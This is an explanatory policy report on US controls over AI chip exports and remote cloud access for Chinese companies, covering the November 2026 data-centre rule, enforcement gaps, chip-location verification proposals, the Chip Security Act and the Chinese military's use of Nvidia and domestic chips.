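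McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's civilian AI developers would also slow the PLA's adoption of AI. That holds if military units keep relying on commercial models, as the tenders suggest. But restricting future training does not remove published models from military computers, and running a model takes much less hardware than training it. For example, a compressed 32-billion-parameter model fits on a good gaming graphics card.

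### Why the chip controls did not cover renting

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology sent or released to a foreign user. A customer who rents a GPU receives none of these, only the results of its calculations. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

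The opinion dates from long before companies trained large language models on rented GPUs. It made sense for a cloud company that sold small amounts of general computing to thousands of customers. By the 2020s it also allowed a Chinese company to use an entire data centre of chips it could not legally import.

Few restrictions apply to cloud access, though the House Select Committee slightly overstated the case when it called them "non-existent". In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the seller knew that the data centre would train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. The warning did not cover a seller who believed that the tenant was building a chatbot.

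The committee wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict cloud access as it restricts exports. In November 2026, BIS took a narrower approach using its existing powers over chips.

### The November 2026 data-centre control

Under the new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule still does not treat the rental itself as an export.

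The control also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian data centre imports chips for local customers and then begins to provide a significant volume to a Chinese company, the owner or operator must get a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export. A data centre that bought its GPUs second-hand therefore has to check its tenants.

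"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. The H200, like the H100, has a TPP of about 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s, or about 95 servers with eight chips each, without exceeding the limit. For the more powerful B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the maximum is 333 chips. Some of the known rental arrangements are far below the limit, and the others are far above it.

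| Arrangement | Chips | Combined TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | 16 H200s | 253,000 | 2% |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, other servers | 8 A100s and 8 A800s | 80,000 | 0.7% |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, simulations | 24 A100s | 120,000 | 1% |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, as reported | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 times |

The first row assumes one server per contract. Even if all the university's rented chips were in one data centre, they would amount to less than 4 percent of the limit. The rule could still affect a military-linked tenant that shared a data centre with larger Chinese customers, because Morrison Foerster's description suggests that the rule adds their computing power together.

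The rule also adds together the chips in "linked data centres", which are sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. An operator that provides Chinese companies with 500 H200s at each of two sites in Malaysia would be over the limit if the sites were linked, because the total would be 1,000 chips, but under it if they worked separately. This part of the rule is an obstacle for an AI developer, because a large training run is difficult to split between unconnected sites. A customer with many small, unrelated jobs could easily divide them between sites.

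BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, because it does not consider them the same security threat. ByteDance could benefit, since TikTok depends on such a system. But GPUs used to recommend videos can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption will need to know what its tenant is running.

### Data centres that already had Chinese tenants

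Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS could, for example, make it harder for them to obtain new chips. This would be a serious threat to an operator that has to replace its hardware every few years, but less so to one that plans to run its existing GPUs until they wear out.

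The rule also takes positions, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", on whether earlier deployments for Chinese tenants were legal. This matters because companies spent billions of dollars on these data centres while the 2009 opinion was in force. An operator can argue that BIS had said for years that rented computing was outside its rules. BIS could reply that the opinion covered the service, not the shipment of chips, especially if a Chinese company chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and was the only user. No court appears to have settled the question.

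The rule's origin may add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS staff will still have to interpret the rule and decide the licence applications.

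### What the control leaves out

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing the loophole that let Chinese companies use restricted chips remotely. This is largely accurate for a company like ByteDance, but much of the loophole remains for a laboratory that wants eight GPUs, because the threshold is almost a hundred times what it needs.

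The threshold also allows substantial model training. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s to train V3. The H200 has about the same processing power for AI calculations, so 757 of them could supply those hours in about five months. A developer would also need chips for experiments, and models have grown since V3. But a company could train a model as capable as those in the PLA's 2025 tenders while staying within the limit at one data centre.

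Another licence requirement is unlikely to change the behaviour of a Chinese dealer who rents out smuggled H200s already in China, because the dealer has already ignored one. Northwestern Polytechnical signed its rental contracts with Chinese companies, so the new control may have no practical effect on those contracts, even if the rented chips were restricted.

The control also appears not to cover data centres in the United States. It applies only when there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and moving a GPU from a US warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The House Select Committee had recommended separate limits on cloud providers in the United States for such cases.

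The rule does not stop a military unit from downloading a published Chinese model. BIS could not easily write one that did, because the developer, the user and the computers may all be in China. The November rule removed an export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, but that category covered only unpublished weights.

### Objections from industry

Most companies had not published detailed objections by early December, since they have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. An operator's total can change whenever a customer rents more capacity or a Chinese investor buys a tenant's parent company, so a data centre could go from legal to needing a licence within a day without receiving any new chips.

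Suppliers object to being held responsible for a customer's customers. Chip exporters, foundries and data centres have to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. If they know about a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain, they also cannot use the EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products with little US content. This is a substantial burden for an honest cloud company with thousands of tenants, but it is hard to avoid because a control that examined only the immediate customer would miss a Chinese company that rented through a reseller.

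ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported on the day the rule took effect that Chinese companies feared damage to their AI businesses. The data-centre operators they rent from have less time to adapt than the comment period suggests, because the February deadline falls 29 days after that period ends, and by then an operator must already hold a licence.

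## Why checks after the sale miss diverted chips

US export controls rely on someone being able to find out where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls provide no way to do this. Designers, foundries, freight companies and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each have some of the information, and each can easily miss a diversion.

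### What each company can see

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many pass through server makers or distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main distributors. These companies rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply resellers, a much larger group of mostly small firms around the world. A server can therefore have several owners before anyone switches it on, and Nvidia may have dealt only with the first.

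Each seller knows its own customer and has a commercial reason to believe what that customer says. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Five months later, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

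The foundry is even further from the final user, and may never see the finished product. TSMC writes in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits our visibility", and that it cannot fully ensure that nobody will divert its chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* explains that a customer's design file contains the shapes and layers to print, which the foundry checks against its manufacturing rules. The file does not identify the final buyer. Sophgo could therefore order dies that ended up in Huawei's processors.

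A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for other people's goods, is better placed to notice a diversion. It knows the destination when a server that was supposed to stay in Malaysia is shipped to Hong Kong. But it relies on the sender's description of the goods, has little reason to open the boxes, and may never see the sale documents that name the end user.

An exporter or its forwarder must file the details of any shipment of goods leaving the United States in a government database that BIS and customs officers can search. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia requires no such filing, so US officials have the least information about chips that go straight from Asian factories to Asian buyers.

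Employees of all these companies may know more than their employers admit. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed on 20 May 2026 and sent to the House, would reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill could help most in cases like Super Micro's, where the alleged organisers included senior staff and a compliance team reviewed false records.

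### The knowledge standard

A company that ships an H100 to China without a licence breaks US law even if it didn't know the rule. If it sells the chip to a buyer in a country where no licence is required, and the buyer sends it to China, the seller's liability usually depends on what it knew. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the buyer would do this, and investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller deliberately ignored or avoided the facts.

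BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs or equipment that would not work at the declared location. A seller who notices one must ask about it. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. But if there are no red flags, sellers have no general duty under BIS's guidance to check what the customer says.

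A careful seller is at a disadvantage. Suppose a new company in Japan asks two distributors for 200 servers with H100s, worth about $50 million. The first distributor asks to see a lease for data-centre space and an electricity contract. The buyer has neither, which is a red flag, so the distributor must investigate further or give up the sale. The second accepts a signed statement that the buyer will use the servers itself. If the servers end up in China, BIS has to show that the second distributor noticed warning signs or chose not to look, which is difficult if its staff asked few questions and wrote little down.

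Not knowing the law is a much weaker defence. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and export risks, reviewed several penalties that BIS imposed in early 2026. Coastal PVA Technology, a California firm, had sold brushes used in chipmaking to the Chinese foundry SMIC, partly through distributors. The company had no formal export compliance policy, and a senior executive said it had not known it needed a licence, but it still agreed to pay more than $1.5 million. Germany's Exyte paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had not realised that US rules covered transfers between companies inside China.

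It may also be getting harder for suppliers to find out who their distributors sell to. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told Kharon that until recently foreign suppliers could require Chinese distributors to give the full names of their customers. Beijing has since instructed Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, and Fisher-Owens expects some distributors to become less willing to cooperate. A supplier can refuse to sell to a distributor that won't answer, but a competitor may take the order.

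### What BIS can check

BIS can also send an officer to visit a buyer, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. It completed more than 1,500 of these end-use checks in more than 60 countries in fiscal 2023, a record at the time. The checks covered everything that BIS controls, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment as well as chips. In 2023, one BIS export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which much of the alleged smuggling passed.

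BIS had about 600 employees in 2024 and a budget of about $191 million. Over two years, the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought servers worth thirteen times that budget. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its workload, and they describe its technology as outdated.

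The main obstacle to checks in China is that the Chinese government has to agree to each visit, because US export officers have no legal power to enter buildings there. According to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, permission to check chipmaking equipment can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors. Chips are even harder to check because they are easier to move than chipmaking machines. A server with eight GPUs fits in a van, so a buyer who had passed one on could use several weeks' notice to borrow it back for the day of the inspection.

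BIS has tried to discourage governments from blocking checks. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy US goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move to add the company to the Entity List. The policy gives a large Chinese importer a reason to ask its government to allow the visit, but it has no effect on a small reseller with smuggled chips, because BIS does not know whom to visit.

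### What Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia control

Countries that make or handle the chips have police and customs officers who can act without Washington's help, but those officers enforce their own countries' laws, which do not automatically include US restrictions. For example, the performance limits in category 3A090 began as a US measure, and no international agreement obliges other countries to adopt them.

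Taiwan requires permits for exports of what it calls strategic high-tech commodities and keeps a list of restricted customers. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to that list, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to send them controlled goods. The permit requirement helps with direct sales, but it is less useful when the buyer is a front company such as Sophgo or a server goes to Malaysia first, because Taiwanese officials see only the declared customer and destination.

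South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods, largely following internationally agreed lists. As in Taiwan, a separate provision can cover unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they are meant for weapons. That provision would suit a sale to a missile institute better than a sale of memory to a commercial chip designer. Samsung stopped some shipments to Chinese customers in November 2026 in response to a new US rule.

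**Singapore** controls strategic goods in transit as well as exports, but breaching US restrictions is not in itself an offence there. Its government has said it does not condone companies using Singapore to get around them. Its enforcement on AI chips so far consists mainly of the 2025 fraud prosecution and its inquiry into Megaspeed.

Malaysia comes closest to controlling the reexport of US-designed AI chips directly. Under its July 2025 permit rule, companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before they export US-origin AI chips or move them through the country. The rule presumably covers Nvidia GPUs that TSMC makes in Taiwan, although "US-origin" describes them awkwardly, because it would have little purpose without them.

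These laws all apply mainly to goods that leave or pass through the country. If a Malaysian company truthfully declares a sale of servers to Thailand, Malaysia can approve it without learning that a Thai company will send them to China a month later. To track the servers, the two countries' customs agencies would have to share records that identify each machine.

### The Applied Materials penalty

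The best example of how US law punishes a reexport involves chipmaking equipment rather than chips. Applied Materials, a California company, makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In September 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC. Three months later, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, citing evidence of SMIC's dealings with China's military industry.

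According to Kharon, Applied Materials worried that waiting for licences could put $1 billion a year of business at risk. Its US factories began sending partly assembled machines and the remaining components to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested the machines, then shipped them to SMIC. BIS counted 56 such shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026).

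The company argued that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines, so they were no longer American. Customs officials use this test to decide which country's tariffs apply to a product. BIS replied that the test does not apply in export control law. Production had begun in the United States, and the South Korean stage added few or no foreign parts. The finished machines were therefore still US-origin goods, and SMIC could not receive them without a licence.

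In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the shipments. It must also audit its China sales twice, and BIS can suspend its export privileges if it breaks the agreement within three years. The Justice Department and the US securities regulator closed their investigations without taking action.

The penalty came more than three years after the last shipment, even though the seller was a large American company that had kept records and BIS had already warned it about this customer. A case against a network of small foreign resellers is probably much harder to build.

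If half the price of a machine is profit, a company that makes an illegal sale of $100 million gains $50 million and, under the cap, risks a civil penalty of at most $200 million. The expected penalty is larger than the gain only if the company thinks it has more than a one-in-four chance of paying in full. This calculation leaves out criminal charges, legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, all of which matter to a listed company. The House Select Committee argues that the cap still leads exporters to spend too little on checking customers, and it wants Congress to raise civil and criminal penalties.

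### Inspections and chip registries

An inspector visiting a data centre needs to know which chips should be there. BIS's licence and export records show what a buyer has received over time, but not what it still has. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry that records each chip's serial number and owner. If every legal resale had to be recorded there, finding a chip with an unrecorded owner would be evidence of diversion. Getting foreign resellers to report their sales would be the difficult part, and may not be possible in every country.

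The inspector also has to confirm that the hardware is real. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly moved genuine serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identities of the people they meet, look for damaged labels and make sure the machines work. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret digital key inside it, which can't be transferred by moving a sticker.

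Video inspection is cheaper but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate convincing live images. An inspector can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, about 0.45 percent, or roughly five chips, needed replacing each year.

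Random requests work well against large diversions. If a company has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 of them has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one that is missing:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Small diversions are much harder to find. If a company with 75,000 chips has sold 75 of them, BIS would need to request about 3,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of including a missing one. Military units mostly ask for one or a few servers at a time, so sampling is least likely to catch the diversions that supply them. A request to deliver chips to a US embassy would also be harder to enforce in Beijing than in Malaysia, because Chinese officials could forbid the delivery.

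### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No other machine can produce the signature, and no signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

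Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so every 100 kilometres between the landmark server and the chip adds about a millisecond to the round trip. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in a data centre 30 kilometres away in Malaysia. The signal needs at least 0.3 milliseconds for the round trip. If the chip is instead in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the signal needs at least 26 milliseconds.

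Real replies take longer because computers and network equipment add delays, which vary from one reply to the next. Suppose honest replies from the Malaysian data centre take between 1 and 6 milliseconds. The checker has to accept anything up to 6, or it would sometimes accuse an honest owner. A smuggler could put a computer in Malaysia that passes the questions to a chip elsewhere over a private fibre line. This works if the extra journey fits into the 5 milliseconds between the fastest and slowest honest replies. Rajaraman and colleagues give a formula for the greatest distance that an attacker could hide:

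distance = speed of light in fibre × (slowest accepted time − fastest honest time) ÷ 2

In this example, the answer is 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2, or 500 kilometres. The check would still expose a chip in Shenzhen that was supposed to be in Malaysia. It would work less well for chips that were supposed to be in northern Vietnam, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 kilometres from Hanoi. With a direct enough cable, a chip in Nanning could pass as one in Hanoi.

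A slow reply does not by itself show whether a chip has been diverted. An operator can delay the reply or route it indirectly, so that a diverted chip looks like one that has not been diverted but has a bad connection. A chip that is still in a box, or on an isolated military network, will not reply at all. BIS would therefore need a registry to identify the chips that had stopped replying, and someone to find out why. An attacker who took control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

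The technology is cheap compared with the trade it would protect. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software inside the chip would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have already tested a basic version on H100s.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a more secure version with a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so the signal bypasses the owner's computer. In their simulations, a fast type of 5G reduced the gap between the fastest honest reply and the acceptance limit from about 39 milliseconds to 2.6. By the formula above, this would cut the distance an attacker could hide from roughly 3,900 kilometres to 260. The chip would also stop working if it could not renew its permission to run. But the design would require new hardware and a private 5G cell at each site.

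### Nvidia's software and the objections to tracking

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their GPUs and can indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The software estimates location from the time signals take to reach servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to offer this feature first on its Blackwell chips.

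Customers choose whether to install the tool. It can help an honest cloud company find a server that an employee has stolen, but a company that buys servers to smuggle them can skip installing it or remove it before shipping them. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. In 2025 independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, objects that the industry wants proof that tracking works worldwide before anyone is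 allowed to deploy it.

The evidence suggests that a basic location check is feasible. It is less certain that the check would withstand a determined smuggler, because few people have had a reason to attack it. Ansari argues that the system should aim to reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than be impossible to defeat. If a chip's owner has to break something to hide its location, BIS at least learns which owner to investigate.

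Customers also worry about privacy. A record of where every advanced chip is would be sensitive, and foreign governments and companies may not want Nvidia or BIS to hold it, even though a location check does not need to read customers' data. The landmark server sends only a random number.

Security is a more serious concern if the system can also switch off a chip. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that kill switches and hidden access would help hackers. Beijing has used similar fears against the company. China's internet regulator mentioned American proposals to add tracking to exported chips when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. A compulsory check could give Chinese customers, and perhaps others, another reason to buy from Huawei.

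### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025. On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

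Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the department 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 to propose rules and a year to put them into force. The rules would apply whenever a company exported, reexported or transferred a covered chip abroad. The department could choose among several methods:

- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all the chips;
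- location checks using a landmark server.

The department could therefore satisfy the law without any signal-delay checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, notes that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can prepare for the visit, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Rehman also notes that the original bill would have required tracking within 180 days instead of a year.

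The June text includes several concessions to the industry. It does not oblige the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to chips, so the department would not have to make anything like the 5G design compulsory. Foundries have no duties unless they also design the chips. The department may, but need not, keep a record of every chip's location and user. It can also waive the requirements if they overburden US companies facing foreign competition and certain other conditions are met.

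Chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres are exempt, including the RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards in the Earthmade smuggling case and the Jetson modules that suit drones and robots. A military buyer with modest needs could keep using these.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text published on 8 December would add requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Its details may differ from Huizenga's June version. If the one-year deadline survives, companies may not have to track exported chips until December 2027.

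Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This might make a stolen or smuggled chip much less valuable to its buyer, but it would require the kind of remote control over chips that Nvidia and its foreign customers say they fear.

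## How much the chips matter to the Chinese military

Nvidia denies that the Chinese military depends on its products. After WireScreen published its procurement study in June 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to think the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Nvidia also told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and that the PLA had been seeking Huawei's chips too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns.

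CSET and WireScreen respond by citing the purchase records. McFaul and Bresnick point out that PLA units were still requesting restricted Nvidia models by name in 2025. Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, asked how many advanced Nvidia chips Nvidia would consider it acceptable for the PLA to have. Bresnick writes in an essay for Perry World House that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency has told Congress the PLA is "aggressively" seeking US chips.

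The records contradict Huang's claim about security, at least for some kinds of work. His argument makes more sense for weapons than for laboratories. A radar has to keep working in a war, when China could not get spare parts from Nvidia, but a research group that runs simulations on an isolated server risks much less. The New York Times suggested that some units might have wanted the chips to copy them or find their weaknesses. That could explain a few small orders, but not an order for servers that had to run password-guessing software.

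"A few dozen" also looks too low. The National University of Defense Technology's 474-server cluster would hold about 3,800 AI chips if each server had eight, though they may not be Nvidia's. WireScreen also found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force had awarded Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells computing power, a 20 million yuan framework contract for GPU time. At the rate Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for H200s, that would rent about 210 chips for a year. But a framework contract sets terms for later orders, so the PLA may not have spent the full amount.

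The PLA seeks Nvidia chips, but that doesn't mean it depends on them. Whether it needs them depends on what it wants to do and how well Chinese chips can do it.

### What different numbers of chips can do

| Number of chips | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running a small model on a robot or drone | A Jetson module for a PLA robot dog |
| 4 | Decision support | Four RTX 6000 cards in a PLA tender |
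| 8 | Running a large language model | Eight H20s for DeepSeek's R1, in PLA tenders |
| 16 | Research on radar and infrared characteristics | Sixteen H100s in a PLA laboratory's tender |
| About 2,000 | Training a large language model | DeepSeek's V3, a civilian model |
| 100,000 or more | Training the leading models and serving their customers | Nvidia's figure for advanced AI systems |

Neowin found PLA buyers asking for at least eight H20s to run R1, and the model's memory requirements explain why. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. Eight H20s with 96 gigabytes each have 768 gigabytes in total, enough for the model and some of the text it is working on.

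Nvidia's comparison with networks of 100,000 chips is therefore misleading for most of these requests. A company needs that many chips to train a leading model and answer millions of customers, but a headquarters with a few hundred staff can download a finished model and run it on one server. An eight-chip server for each of 1,000 military units would take 8,000 chips. ByteDance alone received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*.

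Image analysis can need even less. Bresnick, who favours stricter controls, accepts that several military applications, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. He thinks shortages would matter more if the PLA tried to equip the whole force with language models, decision-support systems and tools for analysing combined sensor data.

Simulations vary more in how much computing power they need. A laboratory can test many versions of a missile fin on a few GPUs by running them one after another, but a detailed model of a nuclear explosion may need a supercomputer. The New York Times reports that units working on nuclear explosive simulations were among those that sought Nvidia chips. China has also built supercomputers with processors of its own design, so these requests do not show that its nuclear programme would stall without Nvidia.

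In a July policy brief, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that even small shipments matter because the military may use each chip to close the computing gap with US models. Small shipments can help a cyber unit or a weapons laboratory, but they can do little to close a gap in total computing power, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The PLA does not appear to be trying to close that gap itself. McFaul and Bresnick say that, as far as they know, commercial companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA therefore benefits from large-scale computing mainly through civilian models, so the total number of advanced chips in China matters a great deal even if the PLA never owns one.

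### The move towards Chinese chips

CSET found no public military orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in 2020, but many of the PLA's newer tenders required domestic technology. According to The New York Times, the Jamestown Foundation found that the military had awarded contracts to companies whose use of Huawei chips was a key selling point.

Government policy explains part of the change. In November 2025 Beijing ordered all state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). State universities kept buying Nvidia's chips, so FDD overstates the ban's effect when it says the ban effectively ended one of China's last dependencies on US chips for AI. Baptista found Northwestern Polytechnical's order for two H200s almost a year after the ban, although a management school's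 server may not count as a state-funded data centre.

Civilian companies have moved in the same direction. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025 (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI*, 2025).

### The "domestic" chips with 141 gigabytes of memory

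The Jamestown Foundation's April 2026 study suggests that some of the shift to domestic chips is in name only, because several universities requested "domestic chips" with the H200's memory size and bandwidth. Live in the Future, which summarises the study, concludes that the buyers ordered H200s "because nothing else would do the job".

The specifications are strong evidence that the buyers wanted an Nvidia product. Memory usually comes in multiples of eight or sixteen gigabytes, so they are unlikely to have chosen 141 by accident. Some of the documents also required compatibility with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The summary compares the H200 with Huawei's Ascend 910B. The newer 910C, which joins two such processors, would be a fairer comparison, but its 128 gigabytes of memory is still less than the H200's 141.

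The evidence that buyers wanted Nvidia chips is stronger than the evidence that they wanted the H200 specifically. Chinese server sellers were also offering a 141-gigabyte version of the H20, which had the same memory as the H200 but a much slower processor, so a buyer who specified only memory and bandwidth could have meant either. The evidence for the H200 is stronger for Jilin University and Zhejiang University of Technology, which named it.

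The study is even weaker evidence that no other chip would do the job. A laboratory may ask for 141 gigabytes of memory because its programs run on Nvidia hardware and nobody wants to rewrite them, or because a salesman supplied the specification. Most of the buyers were universities, not PLA units, so the study is better evidence about Chinese research in general than about the armed forces.

### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

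Chinese companies now ship AI chips in large numbers. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates by the market research firm IDC of data-centre AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent. Their shares of 28 and 34 percent imply a total market of about 2 million chips in those six months. Huawei and the next four Chinese suppliers, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, accounted for 47 percent of the total, or about 940,000 chips.

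By comparison, C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted chips in university and institute contracts over a similar period. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would be less than 1 percent of Nvidia's shipments to China.

Nvidia's figure is puzzling because the company had sold no H200s in China by mid-May and few H20s since 2025. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products it had counted or whether it had included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia cannot legally sell in China. The total may include weaker chips that need no licence, distributors' old stock or smuggled goods.

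Estimates of Huawei's output also vary. Bresnick cites a report that the company would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its US competitors would produce. The New York Times reports that SemiAnalysis expects "millions" of chips, though the two estimates may cover different models. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu claimed the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but IDC's figures for the first half of the year do not support this.

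Huawei's growth may have come partly from dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chip shipments in the first half of 2025, compared with the 200,000 that US officials thought the company could make in the whole year. The officials may have underestimated Huawei's production, but if Huawei used the TSMC dies, it will need more output from Chinese factories to keep growing.

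For the most demanding work, the quality of Chinese chips is a bigger problem than the quantity. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives an estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C has 60 to 70 percent of the H100's performance when running language models. In 4-bit calculations, which companies increasingly use to run models cheaply, it is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei has announced a successor, the Ascend 950, with 144 gigabytes of memory, planned for release in late 2026. Its advertised speed of one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second is about half the H100's.

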